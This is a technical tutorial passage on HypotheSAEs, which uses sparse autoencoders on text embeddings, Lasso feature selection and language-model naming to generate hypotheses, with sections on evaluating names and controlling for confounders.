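The methods described so far need a language model to find a pattern in a prompt of ten or twenty texts. HypotheSAEs, the method of Movva and colleagues, first trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns up to a few thousand features from the embeddings of all the training texts, without using the labels. A regression then selects the features that best predict the label. The method uses a language model only after this selection, to read some texts and describe each selected feature in words.

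This order saves money because an SAE needs only a little arithmetic per embedding, whereas HypoGeniC has a language model read every training example. Movva and colleagues estimate that generating hypotheses from 200,000 Yelp reviews costs about $1 with their method and more than $500 with HypoGeniC.

Training the SAE without labels also widens the search. A network trained to predict the label can ignore a property that usually occurs with one it already uses. An SAE is trained to reconstruct the whole embedding, which favors representing both properties. Its features don't depend on the label, so they can also be used with a different one, such as the speaker's state instead of party. But many features are irrelevant to the question. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the uses of SAEs, lists some features of the Congress speeches, including one for North Dakota and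 one for people named Katie or Kathryn.

### From an embedding to a few active features

The numbers in an embedding are hard to interpret individually, because the embedding model spreads each concept over many of them and each number contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts the embedding into features that are easier to interpret. It relies on each text covering only a few of the many concepts in a large collection.

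Researchers had mostly used SAEs to study the inside of language models, one token at a time. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) were among the first to train SAEs on embeddings of whole texts. They embedded the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine learning papers with the same OpenAI model that Movva and colleagues later used. Some features responded to narrow scientific topics, and others to humorous writing or critiques of scientific theories.

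An SAE has an encoder, which computes the activations, and a decoder, which rebuilds the embedding from them:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(e − b) + b_enc))

ê = W_dec z + b

Here e is the embedding, a list of D numbers, and z is the list of M feature activations. The encoder matrix W_enc and the constants b and b_enc give each feature a score for the text. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is one feature's direction in the embedding space. The reconstruction ê is therefore a sum of at most k directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus the constant b. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimize the squared error ‖e − ê‖² over all the texts.

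In a toy example, the embedding has three numbers, the SAE has six features, k is 2 and the constants are zero. The invented headline "Would You Eat Lunch at This School?" has the embedding (0.9, 0.1, 0.8). For simplicity, the encoder and decoder use the same direction for each feature. A feature's score is then found by multiplying each number in its direction by the matching number in the embedding and adding the products.

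| Feature | Direction | Score | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.62 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.70 | 0 |
| 6 | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0.24 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 0.90 · (1, 0, 0) + 0.80 · (0, 0, 1) = (0.9, 0, 0.8), and the squared error is 0.1² = 0.01. With k = 1, only feature 1 would remain active, and the error would be 0.1² + 0.8² = 0.65. The features have no names at this stage. Someone who looked at many headlines might find that feature 1 is active on questions and feature 3 on headlines about schools.

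Some SAEs use a penalty on the size of the activations instead of a fixed k. O'Neill and colleagues avoided this penalty because it makes the activations systematically too small.

Only features 1 and 3 help reconstruct this headline, so training on it changes only their weights. A feature that never makes the top k on any text never improves, and researchers call it dead. To revive dead features, both groups add a second term to the error, with a weight of 1/32. This term takes up to 2k features that have been inactive for a while and trains them to reproduce what the main reconstruction missed, which is (0, 0.1, 0) for this headline. O'Neill and colleagues had no dead features at the end of training.

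### Choosing the number of features

M is the number of features available for the whole dataset, and k is the number that can describe any one text. In Movva and colleagues' example of restaurant reviews, an SAE with M = 16 and k = 4 might learn one feature for any mention of price. With M = 32, it might learn separate features for high and low prices. Raising k to 8 as well might add features for minor properties, such as the number of exclamation marks. Larger values of M and k give more specific features, but also more that are redundant or impossible to interpret.

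To choose the two values, Movva and colleagues trained SAEs with different powers of two, selected H features from each, and kept the combination that best predicted the labels in the validation data. The labels therefore influence the features, but only through these two settings. For headlines, they combined the features of two SAEs to include both general and specific ones.

The last column of the table below shows roughly how many training texts activate the average feature, which is the number of texts times k / M.

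| Dataset | Training texts | M | k | Texts per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, larger SAE | about 14,000 | 256 | 8 | 440 |
| Headlines, smaller SAE | about 14,000 | 32 | 4 | 1,750 |
| Yelp | 200,000 | 1,024 | 32 | 6,250 |
| Congress | 114,000 | 4,096 | 32 | 890 |

These are small numbers of features for an SAE. Movva and colleagues contrast their roughly one thousand features with the about ten million that OpenAI researchers trained in 2024. The OpenAI researchers wanted to cover language in general, whereas a feature about the Byzantine Empire is of little use for analyzing restaurant reviews. A small dataset also cannot support many features. With 1,000 texts, M = 1,024 and k = 4, the average feature would be active on only about four texts, too few to show what they have in common. A larger SAE didn't improve the AUC on headlines, and Movva and colleagues suspect that there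 were too few headlines for the extra features to help.

Adding features reduces the reconstruction error, but slowly. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs with 3,072 to 13,824 features, two to nine times the embedding's dimension, and found that, for a fixed k, the error was proportional to the number of features, M, raised to a power between −0.12 and −0.18. Doubling the number of features therefore reduces the error by only 8 to 12 percent.

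In the documentation for their *HypotheSAEs* software, Movva, Peng and colleagues now recommend M = 64 and k = 4 for about 1,000 texts, M = 256 and k = 8 for 10,000, and M = 1,024 and k = 8 for 100,000. They also advise basing k on the length and complexity of the texts rather than their number. In the paper, they used k = 32 for Yelp and Congress, four times the value they now recommend for large datasets.

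### Selecting features with the Lasso

The next step is to find the features that predict the label. Movva and colleagues use the Lasso, a regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to exactly zero. For a numerical label such as a star rating, it minimizes

(1/2N) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ · Σⱼ |βⱼ|

where N is the number of texts, yᵢ is the label of text i, zᵢⱼ is the activation of feature j on that text, βⱼ is the feature's coefficient and β₀ is a constant. The second term is the penalty. A coefficient stays at zero unless the feature improves the fit by more than the penalty costs. For yes-or-no labels, the squared error can give way to the error measure of logistic regression.

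The penalty λ determines how many features remain. A large enough λ sets every coefficient to zero, while a λ close to zero leaves almost all of them nonzero. The program tries a value in between, counts the features with nonzero coefficients, and narrows the range until exactly H remain (20 for the real datasets).

For paired headlines, the SAE learns from individual headlines, and the program then subtracts headline B's activations from headline A's. If the question feature has an activation of 0.9 on A and 0 on B, the difference is 0.9. The Lasso uses these differences to predict whether A got more clicks. A feature that is equally active on both headlines has a difference of zero, so a subject that both mention in the same way cannot affect the selection.

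The Lasso considers all the features together, which matters when some of them overlap. In an invented example, restaurant reviews have three features, all scaled to the same variance. "Rude staff" has a correlation of 0.50 with a low rating, "unhelpful staff" 0.48 and "food poisoning" 0.35. The correlation between the two staff features is 0.90, and neither is correlated with food poisoning. If H is 2, ranking the features one at a time selects the two staff features. Together they explain 25.5 percent of the variance in ratings, barely more than the 25 percent that "rude staff" explains alone.

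With λ = 0.33, the Lasso gives "rude staff" a coefficient of 0.50 − 0.33 = 0.17. This accounts for part of the association between "unhelpful staff" and ratings, leaving 0.48 − 0.90 × 0.17 = 0.327. That is just below the penalty, so the Lasso excludes "unhelpful staff". It selects "food poisoning", whose association with ratings is still 0.35. An ordinary regression on the two selected features explains about 37 percent of the variance in ratings.

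However, sampling noise can determine which of two overlapping features the Lasso keeps. If noise had swapped the 0.50 and the 0.48, the Lasso would have kept "unhelpful staff" and dropped "rude staff." A feature's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the property is unrelated to the label.

The Lasso also selects some overlapping features. On Yelp, six of the 15 hypotheses that remained significant on the held-out reviews are about poor service or the staff's behavior, including "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" and "mentions rude or aggressive behavior from restaurant staff." The features behind these hypotheses must differ enough for each to improve the fit, but a restaurant owner would probably count the hypotheses as one finding.

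The software offers two simpler methods that score each feature separately. One uses the correlation between a feature's activation and the label. The other uses a version of the separation score, which is the mean label of the N texts that activate the feature most strongly minus the mean label of texts that don't activate it at all. The separation score favors rare features with large effects, while correlation also takes into account how common a feature is. Both methods are faster than the Lasso, but both can select many near-duplicate features.

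The separation score can also be very noisy. The documentation's example compares the top 100 texts with 100 that don't activate the feature. For a label that is positive half the time, the difference between two random groups of this size has a standard error of 0.07. Among 1,000 independent features unrelated to the label, the largest difference in either direction would typically be about 0.24. On the held-out headlines, all but one of Movva and colleagues' 15 significant hypotheses have separation scores between -0.16 and 0.16. A feature that is related to the label may show a larger difference in its 100 strongest texts, but when effects are as small as those on clicks, many of the 20 selected features could still be unrelated to the label. Correlation is less noisy because it uses every text.

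The current software no longer uses the Lasso by default. Movva and colleagues list the default as correlation in one part of the documentation and as the separation score in another, so it's safest to set the method explicitly. They have also replaced GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which named the features and annotated the texts in the paper, with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. The default settings therefore don't reproduce the procedure they tested in the paper. Other statistical models can also replace the Lasso, and *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) uses the selection step to control for covariates.

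### Patterns the features can miss

If an embedding doesn't encode a property, no later step can recover it. Methods that put the texts in a prompt don't have this limit. As a quick check before training an SAE, Movva and colleagues recommend fitting a ridge regression (one with a penalty that shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero) to predict the label from the embeddings. If the regression predicts nothing on held-out texts, the SAE method will probably find nothing either. Passing the check shows that the embeddings contain some useful information, but they may still lack properties that matter.

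The SAE discards further information. In the toy example, the reconstruction omitted the second number of the embedding, 0.1. Omitting it hardly affects the squared error, but it could have been the number that predicts clicks. An SAE trained without labels can't prioritize such a number, so the wider search can miss information that predicts the label.

Movva and colleagues measured these losses by fitting a regression to the label at each stage of the method. On headlines, the largest loss came from the SAE, with AUC 0.08 lower using all 288 features than using the original embeddings. On Yelp, R² fell little until the features were turned into sentences, which lowered it by 0.06. On Congress, the only loss came from cutting 4,096 features to 20. That suggests the speeches contain more than 20 useful patterns and that a larger H would find more of them.

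An SAE's features can also be too broad or too narrow. If one feature covers all mentions of price, complaints about high prices may cancel out praise for low ones, leaving the feature uncorrelated with the rating. Separate features for the complaints and the praise would reveal both patterns. If the SAE instead splits a useful general concept into many narrow features, each predicts the label only weakly. The Lasso may then select one or two of them, producing a hypothesis narrower than the real pattern.

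O'Neill and colleagues studied such splits by matching each feature of a larger SAE to the feature of a smaller one with the most similar direction. Some features were almost identical to their match, others covered only part of what their match covered, and a few had no close match. Within a single SAE, they also found families in which a general feature is active alongside several specific ones that rarely occur together. Between 23 and 41 percent of the features belonged to a clearly interpretable family. The general feature in a family is correlated by construction with the specific ones, so the Lasso has to handle their overlap.

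A newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, learns general and specific features together. It minimizes the average of several reconstruction errors,

L = (1/|𝓜|) · Σ_{m∈𝓜} ‖e − ê_m‖²

where ê_m is the reconstruction from only the first m features and 𝓜 is a list of sizes, such as 64, 256 and 1,024. The first 64 features have to give a reasonable reconstruction by themselves, which encourages them to stay general, and the later ones add detail. *Glyph* (2026) applies this design to embeddings of clinical data. The HypotheSAEs software includes it as an option, but Movva and colleagues say that they haven't tested it thoroughly and that all the results in their paper come from ordinary SAEs. Another option fixes the average number of active features per text rather than the exact number, so that a short headline can have fewer than a long one.

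Training the SAE again can also produce different features, because they depend on the random starting weights and the order of the texts. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work on language models in which some features recurred in independently trained SAEs, but this doesn't establish how many of the features selected for a given label would recur. A researcher can check by training several SAEs with different random seeds and comparing the selected features. Testing on held-out data doesn't replace this check, because it can't reveal hypotheses that a run missed.

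*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) avoids retraining by using an SAE that others trained on a separate, general collection of texts. Results are easier to compare because everyone who uses that SAE works with the same features. The features are fixed before anyone looks at the new dataset, but they may be too general for a narrow subject.

### The dispute over the usefulness of sparse autoencoders

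Some researchers doubt that SAEs are useful, mainly because of two large evaluations in 2025 that Peng and colleagues summarize. Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained some classifiers on the internal representations of Google's language model Gemma-2-9B, and others on SAE features computed from those representations. The SAE features gave no advantage, even when examples were scarce, unevenly divided between the classes or mislabeled. Wu and colleagues generated texts with and without each of 500 concepts. Four other methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than an SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than SAEs at making a model write about a chosen concept. In response to this research, the interpretability team at Google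 DeepMind announced that it would give SAEs lower priority.

Peng and colleagues accept these results but argue that they all concern known concepts, which the researcher specifies in advance. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original representation, so a classifier trained to detect a known concept should do better with the original. But nobody can train a classifier for a concept they haven't thought of. An SAE supplies a list of candidate concepts that is short enough to search. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" when the researcher doesn't know that it answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. An editor may understand surprise, for example, without knowing that it predicts clicks.

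An SAE could fail at detecting known concepts and still be useful for generating hypotheses, which requires finding unknown ones. Its usefulness depends on how it compares with other ways of finding them. Peng and colleagues report that SAE features lead to better hypotheses than numbers selected directly from the embeddings, but this evidence comes from HypotheSAEs, a paper by the same researchers. They also acknowledge that someone who cares mostly about known concepts, for example to control a model's behavior, may see little reason to pursue SAEs.

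They also argue that unreliable features do less harm here than in detection, because once a feature has a name, an annotator can look for the named property directly in the texts without using the activations. This is true of the final test, but the Lasso has already used the activations to select which features get a name. Suppose 20 percent of headlines have a property that raises the chance of winning by 15 percentage points, and half of all headlines win. The property's correlation with winning is 0.12. If the matching feature is active on only half of the headlines with the property and on no others, its correlation is 0.08, and it explains less than half as much of the variance. The Lasso could then miss a real pattern, and the annotator would never test it.

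## Naming the selected features and checking the names

After the Lasso, a researcher has 20 numbered features that predict the label but no description of any of them. HypotheSAEs has one language model write a name for each feature from example texts, and a second, cheaper model test how well each name fits.

### From example texts to a name

Movva and colleagues name each selected feature in five steps:

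1. The program ranks the texts that activate the feature by activation. It draws 10 from the top tenth and 10 from the bottom tenth, and cuts any text longer than 256 words.
2. GPT-4o receives these as positive and negative examples and writes one property that the positive texts have and the negative ones lack.
3. The program repeats this with new random samples until it has three candidate names.
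4. For each candidate, GPT-4o-mini reads 100 strongly and 100 weakly activating texts and decides whether each one has the property.
5. The program keeps the candidate whose verdicts best match the two groups.

GPT-4o is instructed to name a concrete property that is as specific as possible while still applying to every positive text. For example, if all the positive texts mention golden or Labrador retrievers, the right answer is "mentions retriever dogs", not "mentions dogs". Its names aren't always concrete. It named one feature of headlines "mentions a surprising or unexpected action or outcome", and readers can disagree about what is surprising.

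The negative examples in this procedure do activate the feature, though weakly. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* instead describes the step as using negative texts that don't activate the feature at all. The HypotheSAEs code has a similar default, contrasting the most strongly activating texts with random ones. Anyone who reports names from this method should therefore say which texts they showed the model.

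### Precision, recall and F1

A good name fits the texts that activate the feature and no others. Precision is the share of texts with the named property that activate the feature. Recall is the share of texts activating the feature that have the property. F1 combines the two,

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

and is high only when both are high. Movva and colleagues use it to choose among the three candidates.

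*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit of a neural network is active on the dogs and the cat, so its correct name is "pet". The table adds F1 to the paper's figures.

| Name | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
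| Animal | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Precision alone doesn't distinguish "pet" from the names that are too narrow, and recall alone doesn't distinguish it from "animal", which is too broad. But researchers measure only recall when they show people the most strongly activating examples and ask whether the name fits. Oikarinen and colleagues think this may be the most common check. They tested 18 measures by corrupting correct names, for instance by randomly removing half of the examples to which the name applied, and seeing whether the score fell. F1 was one of only five that passed, while recall and AUC failed.

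### Names that are too narrow or too broad

Movva and colleagues also ran HypotheSAEs on Wikipedia articles that editors had sorted into categories. They labeled an article 1 if it belonged to any of the five most common categories, which the method then had to recover. It described roads in the northeastern United States too narrowly, as "is about a New York State Route", and battles since 1800 too broadly, as "is about a historical battle". On held-out articles, these names matched the categories with F1 scores of 0.71 and 0.36, compared with 0.92 for the name about episodes of *The Simpsons*. The naming step may not have caused the errors, because the narrow name would be accurate for a feature that responds only to New York roads.

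In other cases, the choice of example texts makes a name too narrow. When the positive examples came from the top tenth, one feature got a name about Napoleon, although it responded to European leaders in general. Movva and colleagues therefore drew examples from the top fifth for Wikipedia and headlines, and from the top half for a collection of Congressional bills. They kept the top tenth for Yelp and the Congress speeches.

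They describe choosing the range as a judgment call that depends on the researcher's needs. For Wikipedia, they chose the range that made the names about as general as the known categories, which probably helped the method recover those categories. A researcher with a new dataset can't do this, because nobody knows how general the right answer is, but could name a few features using several ranges and compare the results.

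### Which choices improve the names

Movva and colleagues tested the other settings by naming 100 Yelp features in different ways and comparing the F1 scores with those of the standard procedure.

| Change to the procedure | Effect on mean F1 |
|---|---|
| One candidate name instead of three | −0.04 |
| Five candidates instead of three | +0.01 |
| One list of texts with their activations instead of two groups | −0.06 |
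| 10 example texts in total instead of 20 | −0.03 |
| 50 example texts in total | none |
| Strongest texts against random texts | not significant |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | −0.03, not significant |
| Less or more randomness in the model's output | −0.01, not significant |

Step-by-step reasoning sometimes produced no name. Movva and colleagues expect that it could still help with models that, unlike GPT-4o, were trained to reason.

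Contrasting the texts that most strongly activate a feature with random texts gave more specific names, with higher precision and lower recall. The paper's explanation is that these texts tend to share something narrower than texts from anywhere in the top tenth. Because the comparison changed both the positive and negative examples, it doesn't show the separate effect of using weakly activating texts.

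Some of the gain from drawing three candidates may be luck. An F1 score of about 0.75 from 200 texts has a standard error of about 0.03. If three names are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 0.03 too high on average. Unless the program scores the winning name again on fresh texts, the real improvement could therefore be well below 0.04.

Movva and colleagues tested whether names with higher F1 scores make better hypotheses. They generated ten names for each of the 20 selected Yelp features and compared the highest-scoring name with the lowest-scoring one. The median F1 scores were 0.79 and 0.53. On 10,000 held-out reviews, the highest-scoring names together explained 76 percent of the variance in star ratings, and the lowest-scoring names explained 61 percent. For 17 of the 20 features, the higher-scoring name was also the better predictor. One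 feature's highest-scoring name, "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds", explained 10 percent of the variance by itself. Its lowest-scoring name, about the restaurant trying to respond to a problem or complaint, explained 0.3 percent.

This comparison shows that F1 is informative, but it overstates the check's practical benefit, because a single random name will rarely be the worst of ten. On the Congress speeches, using the first name without any check gave 14 significant hypotheses out of 20, compared with 15 with the check, and the AUC was 0.70 either way. The check accounts for most of the cost, since 20 features with three candidate names each and 200 texts per name require 12,000 annotations. Skipping it cut the cost of a run from $1.29 to $0.15. This result comes from only one dataset, and at these prices there is little reason to skip the check.

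### A bound on what the name can lose

The Lasso selects a feature because its activations predict the label, but the final hypothesis uses the name. Movva and colleagues prove that a name that fits closely enough must also predict the label. Their Proposition 3.1 applies to labels between 0 and 1 and treats the feature as either active or inactive, depending on whether its activation exceeds a threshold:

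|S(name) − S(feature)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / p

S is the separation score between two groups of texts. For the name, the groups are texts with and without the property, and for the feature, they are texts that do and don't activate it. The number p is the share of texts without the property or the share that don't activate the feature, whichever is smaller. Most properties and features are rare, so p is usually close to 1.

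The proof begins with the texts that have the property and the texts that activate the feature. Let a = 1 − precision and b = 1 − recall. Let y₁ be the mean label of texts that both have the property and activate the feature, y₂ the mean label of those that only have the property, and y₃ the mean label of those that only activate the feature. Then

mean label of texts with the property = (1 − a)y₁ + a·y₂

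mean label of texts activating the feature = (1 − b)y₁ + b·y₃

The difference is (b − a)y₁ + a·y₂ − b·y₃. It is largest when y₂ = 1 and y₃ = 0, which gives (b − a)y₁ + a. Since y₁ is between 0 and 1, this is at most the larger of a and b, which we can call m. Similarly, the difference is smallest when y₂ = 0 and y₃ = 1, and it is then at least −m.

The separation score also involves the means for the texts without the property and for the texts that don't activate the feature. The same argument applies to them, but the mismatched texts are a smaller share of these larger groups, so the two means differ by at most m(1 − p)/p. Adding the two limits gives m + m(1 − p)/p = m/p, which is the bound.

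Suppose a feature has a separation score of 0.20, and its name has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.92, with p = 0.93. The bound is 0.10 / 0.93 = 0.108, so the name's score is at least 0.20 − 0.108, or about 0.09. This guaranteed minimum is less than half of the feature's score, even though the name fits the feature closely.

For headlines, the proposition usually guarantees nothing. The largest score among the significant headline hypotheses is 0.26, and the others are between 0.09 and 0.16 in size. If a feature has a score of 0.26 and its name has a precision of 0.70, the bound is at least 0.30, which is more than the score, so the name could have no predictive power. For a feature with a score of 0.16, precision and recall must both exceed 0.84 for the proposition to guarantee anything.

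The proposition is more useful where effects are large. Some of the Congress hypotheses have absolute scores of 0.45. With p = 0.95, a name with a precision of 0.70 and a recall of at least 0.70 would keep at least 0.13 of that 0.45. Star ratings must first be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a difference of 2.5 stars becomes 0.625. The same name would then keep at least 0.31 of that 0.625, or about 1.2 stars.

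A name can predict well even when the guarantee is empty, because the bound allows for the worst possible labels on the mismatched texts. Suppose headlines that activate a feature win 70 percent of the time and other headlines win about 50 percent. A name covers all the active headlines, but 30 percent of the headlines it covers are inactive. The covered headlines would win only 49 percent of the time if every inactive one lost. This is very unlikely for clicks, where no property comes close to determining which headline wins.

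A name can even predict better than its feature. In the earlier example, a property raises the chance of winning by 15 points, and the feature is active on only half of the headlines with that property. The property's name has a precision of 0.50, so the proposition gives no guarantee. Yet the name's separation score is 0.15, while the feature's is 0.13. The feature's score is lower because its inactive group includes the headlines it missed.

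### Balanced samples and hard negatives

The proposition requires precision and recall for the whole dataset, but the program measures F1 on equal numbers of strongly and weakly activating texts. This can make a rare feature's name look much more accurate than it is. Suppose a name applies to 90 percent of active texts and 10 percent of inactive ones. In a sample with 100 of each, its precision is 90 / (90 + 10), or 0.90.

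If instead 5 percent of 10,000 texts activate the feature, the name applies to 450 of the 500 active texts and 950 of the 9,500 inactive ones. Its precision is 450 / 1,400 = 0.32, and its F1 falls from 0.90 to 0.47. The average feature in the Congress SAE is active on less than 1 percent of the speech excerpts. At that rate, the same name would have a precision of about 0.07.

Oikarinen and colleagues report a related problem with samples that combine the most strongly activating texts with random ones. Suppose a feature is active on 1 percent of texts, and a name applies to exactly those texts plus an equal number of others. The name's true precision is 0.50, but a random sample of 100 inactive texts will contain only about one that the name applies to, so the measured precision is about 0.99.

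Weakly activating texts partly offset this bias because they are harder negatives than random texts. A complaint about rude staff is easier to confuse with mild criticism of a waiter than with a review about parking. A name that applies to 10 percent of the weakly activating texts may therefore apply to a much smaller share of ordinary texts. If it applies to only 0.5 percent of the inactive texts in the 5 percent example, its precision is back to about 0.90. *SAEExplainer* (2026) also uses hard negatives. Annotators see a name and two texts with similar meanings, and have to pick the one that activates the feature.

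However, the HypotheSAEs check leaves out texts with zero activation, which make up about 97 percent of reviews for an average Yelp feature. A name such as "uses strong language" might separate furious complaints about staff from mild ones, but also apply to thousands of reviews that have nothing to do with staff. The balanced F1 score is good for ranking candidate names, but it can't be used as the precision or recall in Proposition 3.1.

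A researcher can get a better estimate by calculating precision and recall on the held-out texts, where the feature occurs at its natural frequency. This adds little work, because the annotator already has to read every held-out text in the final test, and computing the SAE's activations on those texts takes little compute. The researcher should use these figures only to describe the names, not to choose between them.

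Even a name that fits a feature well replaces its graded activation with a yes or no. Movva and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why predictions on Yelp got worse when names replaced activations: this loss of detail, imperfect names, and annotator mistakes.

### Choosing names by their effect on prediction

*Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes NLParam, a method that tests whether a name helps predict the label instead of relying on how well the name fits a feature. It doesn't use an SAE. For classification, it trains a small set of units directly to predict the label from the embeddings. Each unit is a direction in the embedding space, and it scores a text highly when the text's embedding points in a similar direction.

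To name a unit, the program sorts a sample of texts by the unit's scores and asks a language model which properties are more common among the high-scoring texts. An annotator then judges the texts against each candidate name, and the program keeps the names for which these judgments correlate best with the unit's scores. The best of these becomes the first name.

The program then improves the names over ten rounds. In each round, it finds the name whose removal would hurt the predictions least. It trains a new unit in that name's place, keeping the other names fixed, and generates new candidate names for the unit. It replaces the old name only if a candidate lowers the loss, the error in predicting the labels. On a test set of news articles with known properties, these rounds raised the average F1 between the names and the properties from 0.58 to 0.73.

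The two methods can select different names. In the example where the feature covers only half of the headlines with a useful property, the correct name of the property has an F1 of 0.67 across the whole dataset. HypotheSAEs would select a narrower name if it fit the feature more closely. NLParam would tend to select the broader name because it predicts more of the clicks.

This requires NLParam to annotate every training text for every candidate. In one application, Zhong and colleagues needed about 100,000 calls to a language model for only 1,024 texts. They also found that the final names can overlap heavily. Movva and colleagues also object that units trained on a label are often hard to interpret. For example, a unit that predicts clicks could combine surprise, a female protagonist and the absence of politics, and no short name would describe it. An SAE's features are more likely to have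 a single meaning.

### Judging a feature without a name

A low F1 score can mean that the language model missed the pattern or that the feature has no clear meaning. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) separates these possibilities with a test that needs no name. A person or language model sees five short texts, four of which activate the feature, and has to find the one that doesn't.

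Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features of a small language model. They found the intruder 65 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by guessing, and 78 percent of the time when the other four texts came from the highest activations. Across the features, their accuracy had a correlation of 0.84 with that of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a language model can do most of this testing. The correlation with an F1 score based on names was only 0.50. That score measures how well a model can tell from a feature's name whether a text activates it, which is close to the check in HypotheSAEs. These features respond to single words or parts of words in a passage, so the figures may differ for features of whole texts.

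If people can find the intruder but no candidate name scores well, generating more names makes sense. If they can't find it, the feature is probably not worth naming.

Another experiment in the same paper is relevant to using weakly activating texts as negatives. Llama 3.1 70B was given five texts that all activated a feature, four from the highest tenth of activations and one from the lowest, and it found the odd one out 51 percent of the time. So for many features, strongly and weakly activating texts do differ in meaning, as the naming method in HypotheSAEs requires. But if a feature responds to a simple yes-or-no property, the weakly activating texts may have that property too. The model is then prompted to describe a difference that doesn't exist, and random inactive texts would be a better contrast.

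Tests of names can also go wrong because of how researchers build the examples. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines stored tests for GPT-2 features, in which a language model reads a feature's name and decides whether it describes the marked words in a passage. In the activating passages, the strongest activation was always on the ninth token. Answering "yes" whenever that token was marked, without reading the name, was right almost every time and more accurate than the language models. HypotheSAEs avoids this particular shortcut because the annotator sees whole texts with nothing marked.

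For SAEs trained on images, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that standard measures of interpretability don't correlate with one another, so the choice of measure matters too. A useful check for HypotheSAEs would also be to swap the names of two features and score them again. If one of the overlapping Yelp names about staff fits another feature's texts as well as that feature's own name does, the two features probably don't support separate hypotheses.

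## Controlling for confounding variables

A hypothesis can predict the label and describe its feature accurately but still be uninteresting. In speeches to Congress, for example, talk about national parks helps predict the speaker's party. National parks aren't an inherently partisan issue, but public land and the parties are both unevenly spread across the states. The speaker's state is therefore a confounder, a variable that is related to both the text and the label and creates a misleading association between them.

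The example appears in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, in which Paiheng Xu, Jing Liu and Wei Ai extend HypotheSAEs to control for covariates (recorded properties of the texts, such as topic or year). They credit the example to the statistician Matt Taddy, who suggested in *Multinomial Inverse Regression for Text Analysis* (2010) that it might be best to account for geography when relating political speech to party, though he didn't do so in that paper.

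Some invented figures show how the association arises.

| Speeches from | Republican | Democratic | Share mentioning parks, in either party |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with much public land | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| Other states | 300 | 700 | 5% |

Of the 350 speeches that mention parks, 225 (64 percent) are Republican, compared with 47 percent of the other 1,650. The separation score is 0.17, which would be large for a headline hypothesis, but it is zero within each group of states. Testing the hypothesis on held-out speeches wouldn't expose the problem, because those speeches come from the same states.

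### Rare subgroups and reversals

Researchers can control for a confounding variable by comparing texts within subgroups that share the same value of that variable. Looking only at the pooled data can lead to wrong conclusions.

The subgroup of interest may be rare. If one speech in twenty is about health, a pattern that sharply separates the parties on health does little to help predict party overall, so the Lasso will probably select its 20 patterns from the other speeches.

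A pattern can also reverse between subgroups. In the invented table below, each group has 500 texts in each period.

| Period | Group A texts with the property | Group B texts with the property | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2011 | 300 (60%) | 100 (20%) | +40 points |
| 2011 and later | 100 (20%) | 300 (60%) | −40 points |
| Both periods | 400 (40%) | 400 (40%) | 0 |

The property strongly predicts the group within each period, but its correlation with the group in the pooled data is exactly zero. A method that uses only the pooled data therefore cannot select the property based on its own association with the label.

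Xu and colleagues propose a separate method for each problem. Both methods change only how features are selected and leave the sparse autoencoder and the naming step as they are.

### Subtracting subgroup means and weighting

The first method removes the differences between subgroups before running the Lasso. For text i in subgroup g, it replaces the activation of each feature m and the label with their distances from the subgroup's means:

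z̃ᵢₘ = zᵢₘ − z̄ₘ(g)

ỹᵢ = yᵢ − ȳ(g)

In the park example, let the label be 1 for Republicans and 0 for Democrats. Its mean is 0.7 in the states with a lot of public land, so subtracting the mean changes the label of a Republican speech there to 0.3 and that of a Democratic speech to −0.7. The adjusted labels of the 210 Republican speeches about parks add up to 63, and those of the 90 Democratic ones add up to −63. They also cancel in the other states, so talk about parks no longer predicts the adjusted label.

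The method then gives each text a weight wᵢ proportional to 1 / n(g), where n(g) is the size of its subgroup. With a squared-error Lasso, it minimizes

Σᵢ wᵢ(ỹᵢ − Σₘ βₘz̃ᵢₘ)² + λ · Σₘ |βₘ|

If one subgroup has 200 texts and another has 1,800, weighting each text in the smaller subgroup nine times as heavily gives the two subgroups equal influence but makes the estimates noisier. By a standard approximation, these 2,000 weighted texts give about as much precision as 720 equally weighted ones.

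The method assumes that a pattern has the same direction in every subgroup, though its strength may vary. It fails on the reversal in the table above, where the property's mean is 40 percent in both periods and the two groups are always the same size. Subtracting the means therefore leaves two opposite associations that still cancel each other out.

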